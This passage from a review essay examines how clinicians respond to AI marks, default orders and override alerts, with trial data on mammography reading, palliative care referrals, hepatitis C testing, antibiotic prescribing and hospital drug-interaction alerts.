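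Eye tracking showed that the readers searched slightly less when the AI had missed the cancer. HealthDay reports a similar change in the 2025 study of 12 radiologists, who looked at 9.5 per cent of the breast area with AI and 11.1 per cent without it, but spent longer on the lesions with AI. This is efficient if the AI points to the right place. Second-reader order should protect the search because the AI's marks stay hidden until the search is finished, but neither eye-tracking study tested this.

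These figures don't measure the AI's overall effect on readers. If the AI misses 16 per cent of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, their overall sensitivity falls by about five points. A gain of just over six points on the other 84 per cent would offset that loss.

### Keeping the AI's result on file

An AI's result may stay in the patient's record, where a lawyer could later find that the radiologist had contradicted it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping the result affects radiologists' decisions. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session, and in the others they saw results from a sham AI that was wrong about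 12 cases. The researchers told them either that the result would be saved or that it would be deleted. In the last session the result was to be saved, and a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that it called normal (4): missed | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
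| Healthy cases that it called abnormal (8): sent for CT | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The wrong results did considerable harm in every version. Keeping them on file seems to have added a little more, as one would expect if people fear making a mistake after going against recorded advice. But the analysis covers only five radiologists, because a sixth realized that the cover story was false. For missed cancers, the difference between "kept" and "deleted" is roughly one decision out of 20, well within chance. For false alarms, it is about two out of 40, which Bernstein and colleagues report as statistically significant. The benefit of the box is also uncertain, because the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had already seen the X-rays three times.

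Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that making people feel accountable for their decisions could make them defer to AI less. Bernstein's result suggests that hospitals would then have to hold them just as responsible for following bad advice.

### Test sets full of cancer

About six in every thousand women screened have breast cancer, so researchers who used ordinary cases would need thousands of mammograms to observe a handful of missed cancers. They therefore include more cancers or harder cases than a clinic would normally see. Half of the X-rays in Bernstein's study showed cancer, and Fogliato and colleagues chose images that experts had disagreed about.

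Enrichment makes the AI's mistakes far more common than in practice. In the Nottingham study, 14 of the 20 cases the AI marked negative were cancers. In ordinary screening, if an AI detects 84 per cent of cancers and clears 72 per cent of healthy women, about one in 750 of its negative results would be wrong. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct negative results in a row has much less reason to check the next one, as the checking model predicts. Test results may therefore understate complacency. When an AI errs as often as Dratsch's, attentive readers can also notice and stop trusting it, a chance they would seldom get at work.

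Readers who expect a lot of cancer, and know that no patient will undergo an unnecessary biopsy, may also flag too many healthy patients. Even without AI, Bernstein's radiologists wanted a CT scan for half of the eight healthy cases, and the Nottingham readers, with a specificity of 21 per cent, would have recalled most of the healthy women in that group. The researchers picked these cases because the AI got them wrong, so the cases may have been unusually confusing. A high recall rate without AI could hide some of the harm from false marks, since readers who already recall nearly everyone can't recall many more.

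It's harder to say how real consequences would change people's response to AI. Bernstein and colleagues think their artificial setting probably weakened the effects, so wrong AI results would do more harm in a clinic. Fogliato and colleagues note that some participants might pay more attention when an animal's treatment depends on their work, which would reduce the harm. Fear of lawsuits could plausibly increase or reduce the harm, depending on whether people expect more trouble for missing a cancer or for contradicting the software.

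### The AI as first reader

In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) replaced the first reader with an AI in a random half of readings. Four radiologists then reviewed the first reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and could accept, dismiss or add to them. Half the time they knew whether the marks came from an AI or a colleague.

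Across 1,760 decisions, the reviewers corrected 213 wrong first readings and changed 68 right ones to wrong. Most of the corrections removed false alarms. The reviewers also caught 20 missed cancers but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found, all of which the AI had marked. They were more willing to overrule the AI than a colleague. Controlling for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first. Knowing who had gone first also raised the correction rate, from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent.

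This extra scrutiny didn't make up for a weaker first reader. On its own the AI had a specificity of 71.5 per cent, compared with 84.5 for the radiologists it replaced. After review, sensitivity was 85.2 per cent and specificity 79.5 per cent with the AI first, compared with 90.7 and 83.6 per cent with a radiologist first. Sossavi and colleagues reweighted the results to match the share of cancers in ordinary screening and estimated 208 recalls per thousand women with the AI first, compared with 168 with a radiologist first. The enriched set may also have made the readers more suspicious, and reweighting can't correct for that.

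Two large Swedish trials tested other arrangements on women attending screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, an AI read each mammogram independently of the radiologists, who saw its findings only when they met to discuss suspicious cases. One radiologist and the AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. MASAI randomised more than 100,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by an AI, which determined whether one or two radiologists read each case and showed them its marks. Radiologists detected more cancers in the AI group, with far fewer readings. Both trials support particular ways of dividing the work, but they do not isolate the effect of order, because neither compared showing the marks before and after a radiologist's own reading.

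In routine use, radiologists may change the order themselves. German screening centres adopted an AI-supported viewer whose list of waiting cases showed which ones the AI had classified as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists read all the "normal" cases in a batch, then switched to a supposedly AI-free viewer for the rest, partly because this made it easier to discuss suspicious cases with colleagues. They had therefore seen the AI's classification before opening the images in either viewer. The habit also skewed the AI group towards easy cases, so the researchers had to adjust their analysis.

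## Clinical trials of algorithm-triggered default orders

A hospital can test a default on its ordinary patients, rather than on the hand-picked cases used in reading studies, because its record software can apply the default to everyone who meets a rule and log what happens next. The algorithm in such trials is often just that rule, which selects patients by diagnosis, test result or year of birth and recommends the test, drug or referral that guidelines advise for them.

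### A referral that goes ahead unless someone objects

Palliative care relieves the symptoms and strain of serious illness, and people with advanced cancer can have it alongside treatment of the tumour. Guidelines recommend it early, but oncologists often refer patients late, sometimes because they think of it as care for the dying or worry about how a patient will take the suggestion. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a default referral in the BE-a-PAL trial. They randomised 15 community cancer clinics in Tennessee, seven to the default and eight to usual care, and followed 562 patients with advanced cancer of the lung or of digestive organs other than the bowel.

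Every Sunday, software searched the records of patients due in clinic that week and added up points for risk factors from national guidelines. Patients with stage IV cancer needed at least one point to qualify, and those with stage III needed at least two. A research staff member then checked their charts and removed anyone whose score was wrong, who had died or entered hospice, or who already had a palliative care visit booked.

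In the default clinics, the patient's clinicians next received an inbox message explaining why the patient qualified. They had 48 hours to veto the referral by replying, and the message asked them for a reason if they did. If nobody vetoed it in that time, a nurse telephoned the patient, introduced palliative care from a script and offered a visit.

Clinicians refused for 31 of the 296 patients and let the other 265 (89.5 per cent) go ahead. Of those 265, 166 agreed to a visit.

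| | Usual care | Default referral |
|---|---|---|
| Had a palliative care visit within 12 weeks | 8.3% | 43.9% |
| Patients who died: cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| Patients who died: entered hospice less than three days before death | 13.8% | 9.8% |

The effect on visits is very large, and larger than Parikh and colleagues had planned for, since they had expected 27 per cent of patients to have a visit under usual care. The effect on late cancer treatment is less certain. Guidelines regard cancer drugs given in the last two weeks of life as poor-value care, so a fall in their use is probably good, but the evidence is only 6 patients out of 92 compared with 14 out of 87. Parikh and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and report a borderline p-value of 0.05. The difference in late hospice entry could easily be due to chance.

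Patients' quality of life did not improve. After 24 weeks, the average change in the two groups differed by half a point on a 56-point scale, in favour of usual care, and chance could easily explain the difference. This is weak evidence that the visits did no good, because about half of the surveyed patients had stopped answering by then. The survey also compared patients who received palliative care in the default clinics with a random sample of the others, which loses some of the benefit of randomising. Earlier trials that did find a benefit offered up to six visits, about twice as many as these patients typically had.

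### Reading silence

The trial's log does not distinguish oncologists who read the message and approved from those who never opened it. The low refusal rate, which Parikh and colleagues take as a promising sign that clinicians accepted the design, could therefore partly reflect unread messages. If clinicians read every message, they objected to about one patient in ten. If they read only half, they objected to one in five of the patients they considered, and would have refused about 31 more referrals had they read the rest.

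The reasons clinicians gave for refusing only help a little in judging whether they were right. They most often wrote that the patient's symptoms or general condition were not bad enough (12 patients), that it was too early (7), or that the patient faced a particular barrier to attending (7). Parikh and colleagues list the belief that palliative care belongs late in an illness among the obstacles that the default was meant to overcome, so they would presumably count many of these refusals as mistakes. The oncologists who refused thought they knew the patient, and nobody checked who was right. In the data that the researchers compared, the patients for whom clinicians refused the default looked much like the rest. Clinicians may have been using knowledge from outside the record or refusing more or less haphazardly, but it is hard to tell with 31 patients.

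The trial provides even less evidence on whether clinicians would catch the algorithm's errors, because the chart check removed wrong scores before any clinician saw them. The check was sensible medical practice, and organisations that copy the default without it shouldn't expect the inbox message to catch wrong scores in its place.

Patients provided another safeguard by turning down 99 visits, more than three times as many as their clinicians refused. A patient who didn't need palliative care could say no to the nurse, and one who said yes by mistake lost only the time spent at the appointment. The stakes of a wrong recommendation were therefore low, and a default that prescribed a drug or cancelled a treatment would need much stronger evidence.

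It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the default. Clinicians in the usual-care clinics were never told which of their patients the software had flagged, so the default clinics differed in the flag, the default, the request for a reason, and the nurse who took over an awkward conversation. The nurse may matter a great deal, because an oncologist under usual care had to raise the subject, explain it and place the referral, while one in the default clinics had to do nothing. A third group of clinics, with the same message and nurse but a referral only if the clinician replied "yes", would have isolated the effect of the default.

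The default also reduced the difference between cancer types. Under usual care, 17.2 per cent of patients with digestive cancers had a visit, compared with 5.5 per cent of those with lung cancer. In the default clinics, the figures were 46.2 and 43.3 per cent. The default may have overridden good grounds for referring patients with digestive cancers more often, or it may have corrected a habit. The risk scores are slight evidence for habit, because needier patients were hardly more likely to have a visit under usual care (9.5 per cent of those who scored above three, compared with 7.8 per cent of the rest).

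### Default test orders

The hepatitis C virus damages the liver, often for decades before anyone notices, and modern drugs cure nearly everyone who takes them. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to offer a test to eligible patients. *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert* (Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of prompting clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to order the test. The software used a simple rule to identify inpatients born between 1945 and 1965 with no earlier test or diagnosis on record.

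At first, both hospitals used an alert that interrupted clinicians and prompted them to order the test or give a reason for not ordering it. The new system replaced the alert with a pre-checked order for the test in the set of orders that clinicians complete for every admission. Anyone who unchecked it had to give a reason. Mehta and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which every site eventually switches, in random order.

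| Test ordered | June to September 2020 | September 2020 to January 2021 | January to April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 41.5% (alert) | 47.5% (reworded alert) | 84.5% (default) |
| Hospital B | 34.5% (alert) | 76.9% (default) | 78.5% (default) |

Orders rose sharply at each hospital when it switched to the default. Over the whole trial, clinicians ordered the test for 80.5 per cent of patients under the default and 42.4 per cent under the alert; 69.9 and 38.1 per cent of patients, respectively, completed it. Because both designs asked for a reason, the required reason cannot explain the gap. The default also saved clicks and spared clinicians an interruption, so convenience may explain some of the increase. The rewording and a new follow-up team, both introduced before the second period, probably account for little, since orders at Hospital A rose by only six percentage points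 then. With only two hospitals, anything else that changed at one of them could distort the estimate.

The laboratory detected active virus in 34 patients under the default (1.1 per cent of all patients) and 29 under the alert (0.7 per cent), a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. By a rough calculation, the default produced about 1,000 more tests and 13 more diagnoses than the alert would have in the same number of patients. That is one diagnosis for every 80 extra tests, compared with one for every 58 tests under the alert. If clinicians had been skipping the test mainly for patients who were unlikely to be infected, the extra tests should have found far fewer infections. So the default seems to have corrected oversights more often than it overrode good judgement, although a few more or fewer diagnoses would change the ratio considerably.

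A default on a test order can do little about the steps between diagnosis and cure. The follow-up team identified 49 infected patients, of whom 39 reached a clinician who could treat them, 27 within the same health system. Of those 27, 16 got a prescription, and the system's own pharmacy filled 12.

*Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets* (Olson, 2015) describes a hospital that turned a default on and then off again. Its order form for platelet transfusions included a checkbox for a follow-up blood count to see whether the transfusion had worked. Clinicians ordered the count after 7.0 per cent of transfusions when the box started out empty, 59.4 per cent when it started out checked, and 7.5 per cent after the hospital reversed the change. The study was not randomised, but few other explanations would fit a rate that rose and fell with the setting.

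Orders for the count fell back to 7.5 per cent once the box was no longer checked by default. If the default had persuaded clinicians that the count was worth having, some of them would have kept ordering it. They apparently accepted it more than half the time without forming a lasting view of its value. This makes acceptance a poor measure of agreement, and it implies that a default for a useless test would have worked about as well. Leis, Frost and Bryce (2017), in *Standard admission order sets promote ordering of unnecessary investigations*, did find in a simulation that standard admission order sets encouraged needless tests.

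In *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023) reviewed 18 studies of nudges in hospital records, excluding predictive algorithms and alerts that interrupt. All nine changes to defaults shifted what clinicians ordered. In one study, hospital staff stopped pre-selecting continuous heart monitoring on an order form, and the share of patients with an order for it fell from 79.1 to 21.3 per cent. The old default had probably been causing a lot of unnecessary monitoring. None of the studies of defaults was rated at low risk of bias, and most only compared periods before and after a change.

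One of these studies also shows why a default on a quantity needs more care than a default on a yes-or-no choice. After a hospital system introduced a pre-set number of opioid tablets for patients going home, prescriptions for ten tablets rose from 20.6 to 43.3 per cent of the total, but the average number of tablets did not change detectably. Presumably the pre-set number raised some prescriptions and lowered others. A drinks wholesaler takes the same risk when it pre-fills every order with the forecast.

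Three of the studies that Raban and colleagues reviewed tracked the effect of a default for a year or more, and the effect lasted. Acceptance may have held up better than in Roth and colleagues' experiment because clinicians get less feedback. A clinician who accepts an unnecessary blood count, for example, rarely learns that it was unnecessary.

### A pre-checked prescription

Prescribing a drug carries more risk than ordering a blood test, and clinicians were much warier of a pre-checked prescription. *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 174 primary care practitioners in a Boston network. Their 2,026 patients had kidney disease and high blood pressure that was uncontrolled despite treatment.

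When a practitioner in the intervention group opened such a patient's chart, an alert proposed a specific drug and dose. For a patient on 5 mg of lisinopril, for example, it would recommend 10 mg. The alert contained pre-checked orders for the drug and a blood test, as well as an unchecked order for a kidney specialist's opinion. Practitioners who declined had to select a reason. The practitioners in this group had also received an email asking them to pledge to follow the recommendations or justify not doing so. For the comparison group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not show it.

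| | Usual care | Alert with pre-checked orders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in systolic blood pressure after 180 days | −11.7 mm Hg | −14.6 mm Hg |
| Blood pressure under control after 180 days | 47.1% | 50.4% |
| Received any of the recommended actions at the visit | 34.6% | 49.9% |
| Received an order for a recommended type of drug at the visit | 10.0% | 24.8% |

Systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell by about 3 mm Hg more in the intervention group. That matters little to one patient but could prevent some heart attacks and strokes across a population. The difference in the share of patients whose blood pressure was under control could be due to chance. Most of the intervention group's fall in pressure also occurred in the other group. Samal and colleagues chose patients whose pressure was high on the day, and an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a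 lower one whatever the doctor does.

As in BE-a-PAL, the trial tested several components together. The alert also told practitioners that the patient had kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, and Samal and colleagues acknowledge that this information alone might explain the result.

A later analysis of the log, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the pre-checked boxes contributed little to the trial's results. Practitioners overrode 59.6 per cent of the 1,243 alerts and put off another 14.6 per cent until the next visit, an option that required no reason. Accepted orders went into a "shopping cart" and still needed a signature, which practitioners did not give about two-thirds of the time.

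| Order accepted in the alert | Share then signed |
|---|---|
| Start an ACE inhibitor (such as lisinopril) | 33% |
| Start an ARB (a similar drug) | 38.8% |
| Raise the dose of an ACE inhibitor | 12% |
| Raise the dose of an ARB | 14% |
| Start hydrochlorothiazide (a diuretic) | 16.6% |
| Blood test | 32.5% |

Every alert offered the blood test, and practitioners accepted it in 28.2 per cent of cases. Multiplying this rate by the share of accepted tests that they signed shows that about 9 per cent of alerts led directly to a signed test.

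The contrast with the hepatitis C order probably comes from the extra steps the blood pressure alert required. A clinician admitting a patient submits the admission orders anyway, and the pre-checked hepatitis C test is submitted with them. The drug in the blood pressure alert was also pre-checked, but it was prescribed only if the practitioner accepted it and then signed the order. She had to do this at the start of the visit, before speaking to the patient.

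Many of the overrides look reasonable. The most common reason was that the practitioner would repeat the blood pressure measurement (22.7 per cent of alerts), and the first reading of a visit is often falsely high. Others would review the chart (15.1 per cent) or talk to the patient first (14.4 per cent), and a few typed that the patient had once had a dangerous reaction to the drug. In Goodwin's forecasting experiment, a similar list sharply reduced the changes forecasters made, but here most practitioners chose a reason and went ahead with the override. They may have had better reasons than Goodwin's forecasters, or the list may have made overriding too easy. Without a version that required no reason, there is no way to tell.

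Yet patients in the intervention group got more of the recommended drugs. Practitioners must have placed many of those orders outside the alert, perhaps after repeating the measurement as they had said they would. Samal and colleagues infer this too. A hospital that judged the alert only by its acceptance rate would have underestimated its effect.

The log also contains four cases of the opposite problem, in which practitioners seem to have signed a prescription from the alert by mistake and learned of it only when the patient got in touch. One patient had noticed losartan, an ARB, on a list of medicines and had never taken it. Four errors among 1,243 alerts is a low rate, but the count includes only errors that patients reported.

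### Required reasons tested separately

The best-known trial of required reasons in medicine had no pre-checked order to confuse matters. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), Meeker, Linder and colleagues studied coughs, colds and similar infections for which antibiotics do no good. They randomised 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three of the following measures for 18 months:

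- *Required reason.* A clinician who prescribed an antibiotic had to write a justification in the patient's record.
- *Suggested alternatives.* The software proposed other treatments.
- *Peer comparison.* Clinicians received emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers.

All practices, including the controls, also received education about the guidelines. The researchers tested the measures in every combination, which let them estimate the effect of each one separately.

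Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports that required reasons and peer comparison both reduced inappropriate prescribing. The evidence for suggested alternatives was too weak to establish an effect. The researchers then stopped all the interventions and tracked prescribing for another year. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the prescribing rates.

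| Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing | When the measures stopped | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Required reason | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the required-reason group and the control group shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Peer comparison kept a significant advantage of 5.5 points. According to Northwestern University, the researchers' explanation was that clinicians who had seen themselves ranked made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image, whereas the required reason depended on a software prompt. But peer comparison is not always enough. Oncologists in both arms of BE-a-PAL had been receiving reports comparing their referrals with their colleagues' for two years before the trial, yet only 8.3 per cent of patients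 under usual care had a visit.

Goodwin's experiment left open whether required reasons work by making people think or by making disagreement tiresome. If writing justifications had taught clinicians that their prescriptions were hard to justify, the lesson should have lasted longer after the box was removed. The effort of writing a note, and the prospect of a colleague reading it, ended with the box. But clinicians may also need a prompt each time to reflect, especially in the tenth consultation of the morning with a patient who wants a prescription, so the relapse only weakly supports the effort explanation.

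*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes an earlier, smaller pilot of the same three measures, none of which had a significant effect on prescribing for infections that clearly didn't call for antibiotics. The rate across all groups fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent in a year. Every participant had completed an educational module and knew about the study, which may have left little room for further improvement.

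Antibiotics for a cold are also close to an ideal case for making a recommendation harder to override. The implied recommendation is not to prescribe, and if the guidelines are right, overriding it hardly ever helps the patient. In the threshold model, making overrides harder can therefore deter most of these prescriptions while preventing very few useful ones. The result supports requiring reasons where disagreement is nearly always a mistake, but it provides little evidence about whether to require them when the recommendation is wrong in three cases out of ten.

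Measuring success by diagnosis also has a weakness, because a clinician who wanted to avoid the box could record sinusitis, for which an antibiotic is sometimes appropriate, instead of a cold. The pilot tracked such related diagnoses, and prescribing also fell for them, from 50.3 to 44.7 per cent of visits for sinusitis and sore throats. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out some relabelling.

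### Predictions from machine learning

A clinician can easily check whether a patient meets a rule based on birth year or a laboratory value, even if the rule is a bad one. A learned risk score is harder to check and is sometimes wrong in ways that no one can identify. One earlier trial, which Parikh and colleagues cite, combined machine-learning estimates of cancer patients' risk of death with default text messages prompting oncologists to talk about the patient's wishes. Treatment at the very end of life fell by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 9.6 in BE-a-PAL. The text messages asked the oncologist to start a difficult conversation, while the BE-a-PAL default assigned that conversation to a nurse, so the difference may have nothing to do with the algorithms.

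A larger test is under way in 181 primary care practices in and around Pennsylvania. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the protocol of the trial, mPROVEN, in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges*. Each week a model estimates every eligible patient's risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months and flags patients whose risk is above a high threshold. One group of practices continues as usual, a second shows clinicians the flag, and a third shows them the flag and adds nudges.

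The nudges turn the prediction into recommendations. If a flagged patient has no recent prescription for naloxone, which reverses overdoses, an alert appears with a naloxone order already selected. Clinicians also see a request for a brief written reason if they start a flagged patient on opioids, prescribe a high dose, or combine opioids with benzodiazepines, sedatives that make overdose more likely. They can dismiss either kind of alert, but it returns at a later visit if the patient still qualifies.

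The flag-only group improves on BE-a-PAL and the blood pressure trial because it separates the effect of knowing a patient's risk from the effect of being nudged to act on it. The default and the required reasons are tested in the same group, but they apply to different prescriptions, so the trial can also partly separate their effects. Any change in naloxone orders should come mainly from the default, and any change in risky opioid prescribing mainly from the required reasons.

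When they planned the trial, Gellad and colleagues assumed that 12 per cent of patients would have naloxone under usual care, 17.3 per cent with the flag and 20.7 per cent with the flag and nudges. With about 800 patients in the main analysis, or some 270 per group, the 3.4-point difference between the last two groups would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the main comparison is between usual care and the flag and nudges combined.

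The main outcome is a score from zero to three, with one point each for having naloxone, avoiding a high opioid dose and avoiding the dangerous combination. Overdoses are too rare for a trial of this size to detect a difference. A patient kept on a high dose loses a point even if the clinician recorded a sound reason for it, so a rise in the score could partly reflect the alert discouraging some helpful overrides. Gellad and colleagues expect results by mid-2027.

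## Override records from hospital prescribing systems

The trials of default orders followed at most a few thousand patients each. Hospitals have far larger records of doctors disagreeing with software, because electronic prescribing systems warn about possible drug errors and log what the doctor does next.

Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots. The software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if the order matches one of its rules. Hospitals typically buy these rules from a commercial supplier and adjust them. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, describe a Boston network with about 5,000 rules for drug interactions alone. If the combination is life-threatening, the doctor can't continue until she stops one of the drugs. If it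 is likely to cause serious injury, she must either cancel the order or override the alert and choose a reason from a menu, such as "will monitor as recommended". Less serious warnings appear without interrupting her. The log stores the drugs, date, patient, prescriber and reason.

An alert that the doctor can override is called a soft stop. It implies a recommendation to change the order, which she can reject with a click or two. Nothing takes effect until she responds, so neither changing the order nor keeping it is a default in the strict sense.

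### How often doctors override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts, depending on the study. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked overrides against patients' records and published guidelines, and judged between 29 and 100 per cent of them appropriate.

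| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risks for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Differences in doctors' judgement are unlikely to explain all the variation in the last column. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but each study used its own criteria. Two of the studies shared an author and covered outpatients over the same three years, yet reviewers judged 12 per cent of interaction overrides appropriate in one and 68 per cent in the other.

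The higher figure comes from Slight and colleagues, who examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, in a system whose designers had already removed many false alarms. They checked whether the recorded reasons held up, such as whether a promised blood test had taken place. If they had classed an override as appropriate only when its reason held up, the appropriate share would have been 43 per cent.

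*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million alerts issued at two hospitals in Riyadh between 2015 and 2017. All were soft stops, and doctors overrode 95.2 per cent of them. Inpatient orders set off more than three alerts each on average. Most alerts warned about duplicate drugs, and a doctor could trigger one by making up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths.

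Two pharmacists judged 79.5 per cent of 307 overrides appropriate. They reviewed similar numbers of most types of alert, so rare types counted as much as common ones. Weighting the results by how often doctors overrode each type raises the figure to about 87 per cent. At that rate, about 570,000 overrides in two and a half years would still have been inappropriate, though this estimate depends largely on five inappropriate overrides among 37 duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers approved a smaller share of allergy-warning overrides, 62 per cent for one type and 43 per cent for another.

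Reviewers call an override appropriate if the decision was sound, so an appropriate override may not have helped the patient. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at adverse drug events. All five are listed as finding more of these events after inappropriate overrides.

### Why a 90 per cent override rate can be reasonable

Dangerous orders are rare, so even a fairly good rule produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders are dangerous. The rule flags 90 of them, plus one in ten of the 9,900 safe orders, which adds 990 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8 per cent. A doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override the other 92 per cent.

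If a doctor overrode every alert without reading it, reviewers who sampled her overrides would still find 92 per cent of them appropriate, even though she had missed all 90 of the dangerous orders that the software caught. A high share of appropriate overrides is therefore weak evidence that doctors read alerts carefully. The share of correct alerts that doctors heeded would be more useful, but reviewers can't calculate it from overrides alone.

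The Saudi figures give a rough upper limit on the share of alerts doctors heeded among those they should have heeded. Doctors accepted about 215,000 alerts and wrongly overrode an estimated 570,000. Even if they were right to accept all 215,000, this share was only about 27 per cent.

Low precision justifies overriding most alerts, but not necessarily ignoring them. In the invented example, reading an alert is worthwhile if catching a dangerous order is worth more than twelve times the effort of reading, which it surely is. Real alerts are often less useful, because the doctor may already know about the problem or the harm may be unlikely. The same arithmetic applies to predictive models used to detect rare events. A better model raises precision, but most of its alerts may still be false.

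### Alert fatigue

Doctors may respond less to alerts if they get too many at once or gradually get used to them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for both patterns in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

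Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline steadily over the following months, as it should have if clinicians were simply getting used to them. Six reminders are not many, and in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

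Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the drug warnings, so there was little room for acceptance to fall further. Nearly a third of a typical clinician's drug warnings repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Removing these repeats seems an easy first step, although the study can't establish that it would make clinicians heed the rest, because clinicians who get many alerts may also have sicker patients or differ in other ways.

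### Reasons that nobody reads

The Saudi system required a reason for every override, but most of the recorded reasons contained no information. For 38 per cent of overridden alerts, the doctor chose the menu entry "no overridden reason selected". For another 43 per cent, the entry was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. Doctors typed something in 13,461 cases, and 68 per cent of these entries were meaningless characters, such as "Gjgfh". A few of the others were useful, including one which explained that the patient was struggling because prescriptions ran out on different dates.

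If each menu choice took two seconds, the requirement used about 2,350 hours of doctors' time. But each override took only a click, and perhaps nobody read the reasons and held doctors to account. *Cranky comments*, by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, reports that hospitals generally keep override reasons for audit, and that doctors sometimes write them as messages to people who never receive them. In the trial described earlier, required reasons did reduce needless antibiotic prescribing, but clinicians had to write a justification in the patient's record.

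Recorded reasons can also be misleading. Slight and colleagues looked at 121 overrides that they considered appropriate and for which the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended". Only 35.5 per cent of these prescribers had done the monitoring. Another 80 overrides were recorded as "other" with no explanation, and the patient's notes contained a possible justification for 70 of them. The two checks were not equally strict, but a manager who assumed that the promised monitoring had been done and that the unexplained overrides were unjustified would often have been wrong on both counts.

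A hospital could help prescribers keep their promises to monitor patients. The Boston system already let prescribers order follow-up tests when they overrode an alert. If the system also pre-selected the test for anyone who chose "will monitor", prescribers would not have to remember to order it.

One menu entry, "inaccurate warning", should be especially useful for finding bad alerts. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined its use in the intensive care units of one American hospital. Staff chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked 93 of these and agreed with 40 of the 48 allergy alert overrides, 21 of the 30 dose alert overrides and none of the 15 interaction alert overrides. Some of the allergy alerts were plainly mistaken, including a warning about a heart drug that appeared because a seafood allergy had been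 entered as an iodine allergy.

Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy records, so the same false alarms could return with the next prescription. The hospital's previous software had let doctors delete an allergy record while overriding the alert, but the new system did not. The hospital also did not routinely use the override reasons to adjust its alerts.

### Hospitals that read the comments

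The Boston group later discovered by accident that override comments were better used to find faulty alerts. A student researcher noticed that some of the doctors' comments sounded angry. One doctor had typed "you are stupid" in response to an alert recommending a beta blocker, a heart drug. The patient was already taking one, carvedilol, but the alert's rule didn't recognise it as a beta blocker.

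Aaron and colleagues then investigated all 120 rules that had received at least ten comments. They found 62 broken rules, which had fired against their own stated logic, and 13 improvable ones, which did not account for something important in the patient's record. Together these made up more than a quarter of all the rules that fired during the study. One alert about low potassium also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, for example because the blood sample was damaged. After the hospital fixed the alert, it fired 474 times a week, down from 977.

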